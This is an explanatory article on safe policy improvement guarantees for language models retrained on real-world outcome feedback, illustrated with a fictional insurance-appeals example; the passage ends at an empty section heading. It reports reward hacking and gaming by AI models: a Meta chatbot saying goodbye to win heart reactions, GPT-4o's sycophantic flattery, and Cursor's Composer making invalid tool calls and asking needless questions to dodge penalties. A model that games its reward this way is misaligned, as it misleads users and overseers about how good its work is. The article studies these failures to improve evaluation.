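# Safe policy improvement guarantees for language models trained on real-world outcome feedback

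## What a guarantee against regression promises

Safe policy improvement is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores for its actions. These methods use a record of the actions of a system already in use, and their outcomes, to produce a replacement that, with high probability, performs no worse, or at most slightly worse. A drop below the old system's performance is called a regression, as in software engineering. The early work was intended for businesses and hospitals. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, observed that a manager will not usually use an untested strategy on customers or patients without some assurance about how it compares with the current one. Developers of language models now share this concern because they have begun to train models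 on what happens after release.

### The loop and its vocabulary

The developer serves a model to users, logs each response with the outcome that followed, retrains the model on the log and releases the new version, whose responses fill the next log. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) calls this pattern "batch online" and describes it as the common one in production. The data come from real users, but each round of training uses a fixed batch, which may take days or weeks to collect. The paper's examples of outcomes are a completed task, a resolved support issue and a purchase. Commercial systems already learn in roughly this way. Cursor turns programmers' interactions with its coding model into a new version every five hours, and Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, train on logged purchases.

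A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt x, the action is a response y, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model answers x with y. The model is trained to increase the reward r(x, y), which here is the deployment outcome, a measured result of the response in real use. The baseline policy is the model that users have now.

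In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner acts, observes the reward, adjusts and acts again. In offline reinforcement learning, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the dataset stays fixed throughout training, and the new policy is deployed only after training ends. The retraining step of the loop is offline in this sense, although the loop as a whole is not. If the log contains no example of an action, the learner cannot try that action during retraining to find out what it does.

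In the simplest setting each prompt stands alone, with one response and one reward, and nothing the model writes affects the next prompt. The technical name is a contextual bandit, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that many methods for training language models on human judgements adopt it. The value of a policy is then its average reward,

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ], with x drawn from the users' prompts and y from π(·|x).

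The symbol E stands for an average over endlessly many repetitions.

A support conversation does not fit this picture. Each reply changes what the customer writes next, and the outcome arrives only at the end. The situation at any turn is now the whole history so far, and the value of a policy adds up rewards over time,

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Multi-step problems are harder for any guarantee, because a new policy changes which situations arise as well as what the model does in them. A model that opens by asking for documents will have different conversations from one that opens with an apology, and the log of the apologetic model holds few of those conversations. (The occupancy measure of a policy records exactly this: how often the policy visits each situation and takes each action there.)

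### A constructed example: insurance appeals

The following example and its numbers are fictional. A language model writes appeals against insurers' refusals to pay. The outcome is 1 if the appeal wins and 0 if it loses, so J is the win rate. Each appeal is a single response, so the problem is a contextual bandit.

The model has three strategies. Strategy A argues the evidence, Strategy B cites the wording of the insurance policy, and Strategy C exploits a procedural deadline so that the insurer defaults and the appeal wins regardless of the claim's merits. Each strategy also has a true value, which represents what the developer and the people affected care about. The true value equals the win rate for A and B, but is −1 for C because the example assumes that winning this way does more harm than good.

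The developer has a log of 10,000 appeals written by the baseline. The baseline has two versions, RARE and COMMON, which differ in how often they use C.

| | Win rate | True value | Share of appeals in RARE | Share of appeals in COMMON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: argues the evidence | 0.40 | 0.40 | 70% | 70% |
| B: cites policy wording | 0.45 | 0.45 | 29.99% | 29% |
| C: exploits the deadline | 0.90 | −1 | 0.01% | 1% |
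| Baseline's mean outcome | | | 0.415 | 0.4195 |
| Baseline's mean true value | | | 0.4149 | 0.4005 |

On average, the log contains one C appeal in RARE and a hundred in COMMON. The COMMON baseline looks slightly better on the measured outcome but is actually slightly worse.

### The guarantee

A method achieves safe policy improvement if the policy it returns satisfies

P( J(π_new) ≥ J(π_baseline) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

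*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) gives the condition in this form, and older papers use close variants.

The two J's are the true average win rates each model would have if it kept writing appeals forever under the same conditions, not estimates from the log. The guarantee in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) likewise concerns the "true (unknown and often unknowable) expected return". Nobody can know J(π_new) before release, so the guarantee has to be stated as a probability.

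The Greek letter ζ (zeta) is the loss that the developer will tolerate, in the units of the outcome. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) gives it the plain name "admissible performance loss". Take the RARE baseline, with its win rate of 0.415. If ζ is 0.01, the floor is 0.405, and a model that always used strategy A would fall below it. If ζ is 0.02, the floor drops to 0.395 and the same model passes, although it wins fewer appeals than the one it replaces. So the word "improvement" in the name is generous. Galesloot and colleagues point out that ζ is slack and that a policy can meet the condition without improving anything. (Petrik and colleagues use the same letter with the opposite sign, for a guaranteed gain, which is a trap for anyone reading the papers side by side.)

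δ (delta) is the permitted probability of failure, taken over the different logs the developer could have collected. If the developer repeatedly collected 10,000 appeals from the same baseline and ran the same training method on each collection, δ = 0.05 would allow at most 5% of the resulting models, in the long run, to fall below the floor. This does not mean that 95% of appeals go well, nor does it limit how far below the floor a model may fall.

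Some authors define the probability over environments instead. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) begins from a version that holds the log fixed. The probability is then the share of environments that might have produced that log, weighted by plausibility, in which the new policy would be above the floor. This is a Bayesian reading, so the result depends on which environments seemed plausible before the data came in.

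An algorithm can satisfy the condition by returning the baseline every time. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm returns "No Solution Found" when the evidence is too weak, and the old policy stays in place. A guarantee against regression is therefore not evidence that a method is good at improving policies. Methods differ in how much data they need before they can responsibly return a new policy.

#### What the condition leaves out

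J is an average, so it can rise even when results for a small group of appeals get much worse. Suppose that 5% of appeals concern rare diseases, and that the baseline wins 41.5% of these and 41.5% of the rest. A new model that won 45% of the ordinary appeals and none of the rare-disease ones would have an overall win rate of 42.75%, so it would meet the condition even with ζ set to zero.

The average also covers only the measured outcome. A model that used strategy C in every appeal would have J = 0.90, more than twice the baseline's figure, but a true value of −1. It would still meet the definition of a safe policy improvement by a wide margin. Nothing in the formula rules this model out, though whether a particular method would produce it depends on the log and the training.

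Finally, the condition refers to the environment that produced the data. Thomas and colleagues assume stationarity, meaning that the mechanisms that generate situations and rewards do not change. If they do change, the probabilities are only approximate. They mention that advertisers commonly retrain their targeting every day because user behavior drifts. The appeals example has a worse problem than drift, because the new policy could itself change how insurers behave. The log records their behavior when at most one appeal in a hundred exploited the deadline. If every appeal did so, an insurer would presumably track its deadlines more carefully.

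Even if the world does not change, a log supports conclusions about a different policy only under further conditions. In *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026) set out these conditions for policies that write text. The recorded outcome must be the one that the recorded action produces. Nothing outside the record may have influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. The baseline must give some probability to every action that the new policy would take. Schweisthal and colleagues consider this last condition, called overlap, often implausible for text, because a model's responses to any one prompt cluster in a tiny fraction of what it could have written.

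### Other things called safe

Laroche and colleagues call safety an "overloaded term" in reinforcement learning, and work on language models has given it further meanings. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant trained at Anthropic with harmlessness as one of two aims. Harmlessness can be judged from a model's behavior alone, whereas safe policy improvement only compares a new model with its baseline. If the baseline gives dangerous medical advice and the measured outcome is user satisfaction, the new model may give the same advice and still meet the guarantee.

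Harmlessness can have its own high-confidence guarantee. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train a cost model on human judgements about which of two responses is more harmful. They then require the new model's average cost to stay under a fixed threshold with probability at least 1 − δ, and check this on prompts held back from training. The statistics closely resemble those of Thomas and colleagues (Philip Thomas is an author of both papers), but a model can meet either guarantee without meeting the other. For example, it could pass the harm test while being less useful than its predecessor. The harm test also has a weakness much like the one in the appeals example, because it bounds the cost model's scores, which are only as good as the human judgements used to train it.

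Safe exploration is a different problem. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, including physical robots, that learn by acting. It requires the expected cost of the agent's behaviour to stay within a budget in every episode of learning, but allows poor performance as long as the behaviour is safe. Offline training doesn't need this protection, because the new policy does not act until it is released.

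Galesloot and colleagues point out that the best-known algorithm in their field guarantees approximate improvement over a baseline assumed to be safe, but does not bound the actual safety of the resulting policy. They propose a shield, which removes actions whose worst-case chance of leading to an unsafe state is too high. This works if somebody can list the unsafe states beforehand, which in the appeals example would mean thinking of the deadline.

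### Where the idea came from

These methods derive from conservative policy iteration, which *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proposed to prevent overconfident updates. The standard method at the time was to estimate the value of every action under the current policy, then switch in every state at once to the action with the highest estimate. If the estimates are off by up to ε, the new policy can be worse than the old one by as much as 2γε/(1−γ), which is 38ε when the discount factor γ is 0.95.

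Kakade and Langford moved only part of the way:

π_new = (1 − α)π_old + απ_greedy.

Here π_greedy is the policy that picks the actions that look best, and α is a small step. Let 𝔸 be the average advantage of the greedy policy's actions over the old policy's, in the situations that the old policy visits, and let R be the largest possible reward. If 𝔸 is positive, the step α = (1−γ)𝔸/4R guarantees a gain of at least 𝔸²/8R. With R = 1, γ = 0.95 and an advantage of 0.1, α is only 0.00125, so the new policy follows the greedy one about once in 800 choices. The method also needs to act in the environment and restart it from situations the experimenter chooses, which no developer can do with real customers. Thomas and colleagues tried it on a small grid puzzle and found that it needed more data than their graphs covered before it changed the policy at all.

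They worked from an existing log instead. The user picks a performance floor and a δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below the floor with probability at most δ. Setting the floor at J(π_baseline) − ζ gives the condition above. The algorithm uses one fifth of the data to find a candidate policy and the rest to test it. With δ = 0.05, they saw no wrongly approved policies on the grid puzzle or on an advertising problem built from a Fortune 20 company's data, and an error rate below 0.6% on a standard control task. Error rates this far below the permitted 5% suggest that the test is somewhat stricter than it needs to be, and a stricter test needs more data to approve a policy.

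Petrik and colleagues objected that accepting or rejecting a new policy as a whole is wasteful. A log may contain plenty of data on some situations and little on others, and a sensible policy would depart from the baseline only where the evidence is good. They considered every environment compatible with the data and looked for the policy with the largest worst-case gain over the baseline, always comparing the two policies in the same environment. The usual test compared the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case, which is so strict that the baseline can fail when compared with itself if uncertainty is large.

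One of their examples has two possible environments and two actions. One action gains 1 over the baseline in the first environment and nothing in the second, and the other action does the reverse. Choosing between them by coin toss guarantees an expected gain of one half, whereas always taking the same action guarantees no gain. But finding the policy with the largest guaranteed gain is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves the problem efficiently in general. Laroche and colleagues later settled for a simpler rule, which copies the baseline's probability for any action that appears too few times in the log.

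Counting works when situations and actions fit in a table. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) notes that existing guarantees largely concern this tabular, offline case. Appeal letters rarely recur word for word, so a rule that counts repetitions has little to count until someone sorts the letters into kinds. The example simply assumes such kinds and labels them A, B and C.

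## Choosing the outcome and the baseline

The condition J(π_new) ≥ J(π_baseline) − ζ can be applied to any measured outcome J, from successful appeals to heart emojis under chat messages. Before collecting any data, a developer must choose which outcome J measures, how long to wait for it, whose interactions to average over, which model to use as the baseline, and how large ζ and δ may be. The problems that Cursor, Meta and OpenAI have reported from training on users' reactions began with these choices.

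### The outcome and its time window

Some outcomes arrive within seconds. Cursor's Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts the suggestion with a keypress or ignores it. Cursor trains Tab on these decisions, which come from more than 400 million requests a day. In September 2025 Cursor announced a version that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. Showing fewer unwanted suggestions is an improvement, but a model could also raise its accept rate by no longer suggesting difficult edits.

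Cursor waits longer for feedback on Composer, its agent that edits files and runs commands. It looks at whether an edit stays in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that this feedback arrives within an hour of the edit. An edit can survive for an hour and still contain a bug that surfaces a month later. But Cursor produces a new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) as often as every five hours, so if it waited a month for the outcome, it would be training on the work of a model up to 144 checkpoints old.

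*Echo* (Dong, Liang et al., 2026) ends the window at an event rather than after a fixed time. When Tencent's code completion system makes a suggestion, it records the text before and after the cursor. The window ends when the programmer moves to another file or edits either of those passages. A second language model then trims the code between them to the length of one suggestion, and the result becomes the correct answer for the next round of training. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The method assumes that programmers are responsible for the result and so keep correcting the code until it works. That is reasonable for professionals at work, but wrong whenever somebody abandons a file half finished.

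Intercom charges businesses $0.99 for each customer problem that its support agent, Fin, resolves. A problem counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves after an answer without asking for more help. A frustrated customer who gives up therefore counts as a success, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation. But a participant in the company's forum pointed out that this correction misses a customer who emails three days later (*Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, 2026).

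These definitions matter more now that Intercom trains on outcomes. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that the company built Fin Apex 1.0 using reinforcement learning on real resolution outcomes, and that the model resolved 73.1% of customer issues, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The training signal may be finer than the billing rule, since Intercom says it also taught the model to distinguish a resolved issue from a customer who is still frustrated. Still, a model could gain two percentage points by leaving a few more customers too discouraged to write back. Fin reports that the successor, Apex 2.0, has 16.5% fewer hallucinations than Apex 1.0 and 8.6% more *confirmed* resolutions, which discouraging customers would not increase.

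### Whose results enter the average

An average over interactions gives most weight to the people who use a product most. *Quality Over Clicks* (2026), which studies suggested queries in an e-commerce app, measures engagement both by counting each user once and by counting every participation. These two ways of counting can give very different results. Suppose ten users write 90 prompts each, ninety users write one each, and the baseline succeeds half the time for both groups. If the success rate for the ten rose by just over five percentage points, the average over prompts would rise even if every prompt from the other ninety failed.

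The prompts also depend on the model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can raise its score by leading users to send prompts that it handles well. For example, a fictional coding model's edits survive in 80% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. Users send equal numbers of each, so the average is 60%. Its replacement's edits survive in only 78% of easy tasks and 38% of hard ones. Users then send fewer hard tasks, which fall to a fifth of all requests, and the average rises to 70% although the new model is worse at both kinds of task. With the old mix of prompts it would score 58%, so a test on prompts logged before the replacement would reveal the decline.

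A short trial can also miss a real improvement. If a new model is better only at hard tasks, its average outcome hardly changes until users discover this and send it more hard tasks.

### The model that sets the floor

Jackson and colleagues compare each candidate with the checkpoint before it. After every update, they run the candidate through a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, and release it if they find no significant regressions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes CursorBench as tasks taken from the coding sessions of Cursor's engineers, with a median of 181 changed lines. These tasks are separate from the user signals used in training, so a model can game those signals without scoring higher on the tasks. For the same reason, good scores do not guarantee good outcomes for customers. In describing the later Composer 2.5, Cursor says that existing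 benchmarks do not capture communication style and calibration of effort well.

Finding no significant regression is also a weaker condition than the one for safe policy improvement. A small test rarely finds a significant regression, so a developer could pass more models by testing less. A candidate with too little evidence to support it fails under the guarantee.

The previous checkpoint is a convenient baseline because the newest log consists of its responses, and users have hardly changed since. But this baseline changes with every release, so small permitted losses can add up. With a fixed baseline, such as the version in use on 1 January, the floor stays the same, but the developer must either keep serving that version to some customers, who may get a worse product, or rely on a log of January's users. A developer can also use both baselines, with a small ζ against the last checkpoint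 and a second floor against January's model.

Published comparisons sometimes use neither. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that documented gains from reinforcement learning in production are measured against the established method. Intercom measured its two-point lead against GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, but its *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026) names Claude Sonnet 4.0 as the model that had recently been writing Fin's answers. The announcement also reports that one large gaming company's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% overnight. This is closer to the right comparison, but it covers a single customer, and Intercom had never seen a jump that large from one change.

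### Meta's experiment with hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's chatbot on Love Reactions, the heart emojis that users can attach to a reply. They chose hearts partly because hearts predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. A ten-point rise in a user's first-day heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

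Users leave a heart on only about one message in a thousand, so the team first built a predictor. They took a small language model, Llama 3 8B, replaced its output layer with a classifier, and trained it on a million conversations, of which 100,000 had a heart. The predictor takes up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt and the reply, and estimates the probability that the reply will get a heart. The team tested it on ten earlier chatbot versions, none of which had been trained to raise the predictor's score. Across these versions, the average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests.

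The team then trained three versions of a larger model. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness score and 0.3 to a safety score, but the weight on the heart predictor was 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for a moderate version and 0.3 for an aggressive one. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and 28% with the aggressive one. The largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and companionship.

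The aggressive version also ended conversations for no reason. In one exchange, a user typed gibberish several times and the model kept saying goodbye. "Bye" appeared in 0.72% of the baseline's messages, 2.0% of the moderate version's and 2.8% of the aggressive one's, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a good conversation. Messages containing "bye" were therefore twice as likely as the average message to have a heart in the training data, and the model learned to say goodbye even when the conversation hadn't been good.

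Han and colleagues suggested using the predictor, alongside other checks, to block any release that would reduce hearts. The predictor's average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, so both would have passed this check.

### How large ζ and δ can be

The same experiment shows that a small ζ makes the gain hard to estimate precisely. Even with a million prompts per version, the 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's gain runs from 0.7% to 19%. That calculation assumes that all prompts are independent, but prompts from the same user are not, so the true interval is probably wider and may include zero.

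Suppose that a new model is exactly as good as its baseline and the developer wants to confirm this with a live test. If the outcome is yes or no and occurs at rate p, the number of prompts needed for each model is roughly

n ≈ 2p(1 − p)(z/ζ)²,

where z is 1.645 for δ = 0.05. With hearts at p = 0.001 and ζ at 1% of that rate, n is about 54 million, and even then the test approves the model only half the time. For appeals with a win rate of 0.415, the same relative precision takes about 76,000 appeals per model. A common outcome is much cheaper to guarantee than a rare one.

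Halving the permitted loss ζ quadruples the data required. Lowering the risk of failure δ from 5% to 1% raises z to 2.33, which only doubles the data, so a developer needs less extra data to cut the risk fivefold than to halve the permitted loss. The lower risk is worth the extra data when releases are frequent. At Cursor's fastest pace, about 34 releases a week, δ = 0.05 would permit an average of one or two bad releases a week.

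A small ζ can also block a repair. Suppose the developer of the appeals model starts from the COMMON baseline, which exploits the deadline in 1% of appeals, and trains a new model that argues the evidence in those cases instead. The true value rises from 0.4005 to 0.4145, but the win rate falls from 0.4195 to 0.4145. With ζ = 0.004, the floor is 0.4155, so the better model is rejected. The developer then has to accept a larger ζ or change the outcome, which would require working out the baseline's value again.

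### One outcome or several

Meta's versions look less successful when hearts are not the only outcome. These are the figures that Han and colleagues give for all three:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score (higher is better) | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

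If helpfulness and safety must not fall at all, neither trained version qualifies. Han and colleagues thought the moderate one struck a healthy balance, and a developer may reasonably agree, but that means setting ζ above zero for helpfulness and safety. Their training used a weighted mixture of objectives, in which a gain on one can offset a loss on another. A separate floor for each outcome limits such a loss to that outcome's ζ. For future work, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, which is closer to using a separate floor.

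Adding floors does not require a smaller δ for each check. A model that has fallen too far on any one outcome is accepted only if it passes the check for that outcome, and the probability of that is at most δ. However, adding floors also causes more good models to fail. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent checks has only a 59% chance of passing all five.

Cursor also reports several outcomes from live tests with Composer 1.5. Edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13% and latency fell by 10.3%. All three improved, but Jackson and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the measures are not independent evidence because people who wait less may also complain less.

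### What OpenAI's tests missed

Measuring several outcomes helps only if at least one of them would detect the harm. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

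Before release, offline evaluations generally looked good. A small live test tracked measures such as ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and its results suggested that users liked the model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because of the positive user results. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version.

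This update would probably have passed a valid guarantee for thumbs-up ratings, because people do seem to have liked it, as the test indicated. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. That focus was a mistake about the time window as well as the outcome. The company has since promised to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when the live test looks good. In effect, this adds an outcome that nobody can yet measure well and leaves the check to human judgement.

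### Whether users expose the hacks

Jackson and colleagues are more optimistic about learning from real users. They argue that a model that cheats in a simulated environment gets a higher score, while real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get something done. In their view, each attempted hack therefore reveals a problem that the developer can use to improve the training.

Composer calls tools to do things such as read a file or run a command. Cursor's pipeline originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the average reward covered only the remaining examples. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those examples never received a negative reward. Training makes low-scoring actions less likely, so an action that isn't scored becomes relatively more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative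 examples.

In the second, subtler hack, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it was not penalized for code it did not write. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not penalize asking too many. The rate of editing would have collapsed if the engineers had not noticed it falling and changed the reward function. If the outcome is the share of edits that persist, this hack even improves it, because only the safe edits remain. Intercom's billing rule has the opposite bias, because a clarifying question that the customer ignores earns nothing, while a poor answer followed by silence counts as a resolution.

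The second example only partly supports the argument, because Jackson and colleagues credit their own monitoring with catching the hack. Monitoring also works without real users. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* recounts that during simulated training, engineers saw the model leave long chains of reasoning in code comments or use no tool but the terminal, and they added rewards to correct such behavior.

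The argument is strongest when the user is the one harmed. A programmer who asked for an edit and got a needless question has lost time, and can complain within the hour. With sycophancy, the user enjoys the agreement now, and the harm comes later or falls on a relative or colleague. ChatGPT's users helped expose the problem, but only after the update had gone out to everyone, and the ratings in the small test had favored the update.

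In the appeals example, a patient who wins because the insurer missed a deadline has no reason to complain, and the log records a 1. The insurer pays, and perhaps other policyholders do too through their premiums, but none of them rates the letter. Adding more users would therefore add more 1s to the log without producing any bug reports.

The developer could bring the other side's interests into the outcome by asking an independent reviewer to score a random sample of won appeals on their merits, and by requiring that this score not fall either. The baseline affects whether the reviewer would notice the trick. About four of 200 won appeals from COMMON would be deadline wins, but the developer would need to sample about 4,600 from RARE to expect one.

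## Logging data that cover what the new model will do

A log of 10,000 appeals from the RARE baseline contains one deadline appeal on average, and about 37% of such logs would contain none. A developer who trained on a log with no deadline appeals would have no evidence about Strategy C, however much data it contained on A and B. Coverage is how well the logged data represent the actions that the new policy would take. The literature uses several versions of coverage, some much stronger than others.

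### Support, counts and ratios

The weakest form of coverage is support, which Schweisthal and colleagues call overlap. It requires π_baseline(y|x) to be above zero wherever π_new(y|x) is. RARE supports Strategy C even though it uses the strategy only once in 10,000 appeals, because support only means that the action would turn up in a long enough log.

A count condition applies to the log the developer has. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) allows a change only to actions that appear at least a set number of times in the same situation, and otherwise leaves the decision to the baseline. With a threshold of 50, Strategy C would almost always qualify in COMMON, where it has about a hundred examples, and never in RARE. A hundred appeals are enough to estimate a 90% win rate to within about six percentage points.

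The third version caps the importance weight, w = π_new(y|x)/π_baseline(y|x), also called the density ratio. A policy that always used Strategy C would have a weight of 100 against COMMON and 10,000 against RARE. This condition depends on the new policy as well as the log. If a new policy only doubled RARE's use of C, from 0.01% to 0.02%, the weight would be 2, even though the log holds about one example of C. A low ratio therefore means that the new policy relies on an action little more than the old one did, even if little is known about that action. Sharma and colleagues warn that the ratio can be arbitrarily large in real datasets.

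### The average weight

The largest weight may belong to a response that the new policy hardly ever gives, so it is often more useful to average the weights over the new policy's own responses. For one prompt,

E_new[w] = Σ π_new · (π_new/π_baseline) = Σ π_baseline · w² = E_baseline[w²].

The chi-squared divergence is the average of (w − 1)² under the baseline. Since w itself averages 1 under the baseline, multiplying out the square gives χ² = E_baseline[w²] − 1, and so

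E_new[w] = 1 + χ².

(Some papers put a factor of ½ in front of the divergence, and the formula then becomes 1 + 2χ².)

For a new model that uses A in 30% of appeals, B in 60% and C in 10%, the average weight against COMMON is 0.3²/0.7 + 0.6²/0.29 + 0.1²/0.01, or about 2.4. Against RARE it is about 101, almost entirely because of C. Dividing the size of the log by the average weight gives a rough effective sample size for judging this model, which is about 4,200 for COMMON's 10,000 appeals and about 99 for RARE's. The KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of w, rises only from 0.41 for COMMON to 0.85 for RARE.

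No training method can do well in every case when the average weight is high. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a developer who has a reward model, meaning a model that predicts the reward of a response. Let ε be the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the baseline's responses. For any algorithm and any C̄ of at least 16, there is a case where the result falls short of a better policy, with average weight at most C̄, by at least ¼ε√C̄. With ε = 0.05 and C̄ = 101, the shortfall is at least about 0.126, more than twice the reward model's typical error on the baseline's responses.

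### One policy or every policy

*A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of coverage. All-policy coverage requires one ceiling on the weight that holds for every possible policy, while single-policy coverage requires a ceiling only for one policy of interest. In RARE, the all-policy ceiling is 10,000, because one possible policy always exploits the deadline. The ceiling for the policy that always cites the insurance policy's wording is 3.3. In multi-step problems, the weight compares occupancy measures, because the new policy must also reach situations that the log contains.

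A cautious learner needs only the weaker kind of coverage. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a learner that rates each action by the lowest average outcome the data plausibly allow. When there is only one kind of situation, its shortfall against a comparison policy is at most on the order of √(C*/N), where C* is that policy's largest weight and N is the size of the log. Ignoring constants and logarithms, RARE's log gives a bound of 0.018 for always using B, which is a useful guarantee. For always using C, the bound is 1, the whole range of the outcome, so it guarantees nothing. In COMMON, the bound for C is 0.1. The developer can therefore learn to do nearly as well as "always B" from RARE's log, even though it contains almost no data on C.

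Some training methods lose this advantage. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that DPO needs data that cover all responses, since it can otherwise move probability to responses absent from the data. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gives probability only to responses that the reference model could produce.

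### A small change repeated 500 times

These calculations treated a strategy as one action, but a language model writes an appeal as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a letter has 500 tokens and the baseline gave each one a probability of 90%, which is a high estimate. The chance that it would write the same letter again for the same prompt is 0.9⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²³, so almost every combination of prompt and letter in the log has a count of one.

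The same multiplication affects the weights. *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the weight of a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences compound and the variance grows exponentially with length. If the new model gives each token of a 500-token letter 1.02 times the baseline's probability (for example, 51% instead of 50%), the letter's weight is 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000.

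That is the extreme case, because the new model cannot favor every token of every letter. If each token is a choice between two options, which the baseline splits 50–50 and the new model splits 51–49, the largest weight is still 20,000, but the average weight over the new model's letters is only 1.2. With a 55–45 split the average is 145, and with 60–40 it is about 330 million. A log may therefore cover a lightly retrained model reasonably well but be nearly useless for one that has changed more.

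Many training systems avoid the product by weighting each token separately. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) points out that this corrects the probability of each token given the preceding text, but doesn't correct for that text having come from the old model. The remaining error grows with the drift over the whole response. Other systems take the 500th root of the weight, which turns 20,000 back into 1.02. Shen and colleagues note that this biases the estimate.

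*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that is less sensitive to length. This measure, the coverage profile, is the share of a policy's responses that have a weight of at least N. For the model that uses C in 10% of appeals, the share with a weight of 100 or more is 10% against RARE and zero against COMMON. Chen and colleagues used the profile to compare language models with their training text. On a graph puzzle, the KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to sequence length, while the profile did not depend on length. They also proved that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N sampling to succeed. This method draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Nobody can compute the profile exactly in their setting, because the true probabilities behind the training text are unknown. But a developer comparing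 two of its own models has both models' probabilities, so it can estimate the profile.

### Tokens that the baseline cannot write

*Stale but Stable* (2026) notes that sampling settings can cause support to fail. With top-p set to 0.95, for example, the sampler keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and gives all others a probability of zero. If the new model would write one of the excluded tokens, importance weights cannot correct for it because the log has no record of that choice to reweight.

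One fix is to apply the old sampler's cut to the new model during training, so that it can choose only among the same tokens. That works as long as the new model keeps to those tokens after release, but it may not if it then makes its own top-p cut. The other fix, which *Stale but Stable* adopts, is to turn truncation off while collecting data. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) lists several training frameworks that now do one or the other by default. A deployment log, however, comes from whatever settings the product uses, and a top-p of 0.95 is a commonly cited setting for open models. Turning truncation off for all customers might make the product worse, so a developer could turn it off for a small random share of requests.

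### Grouping letters into strategies

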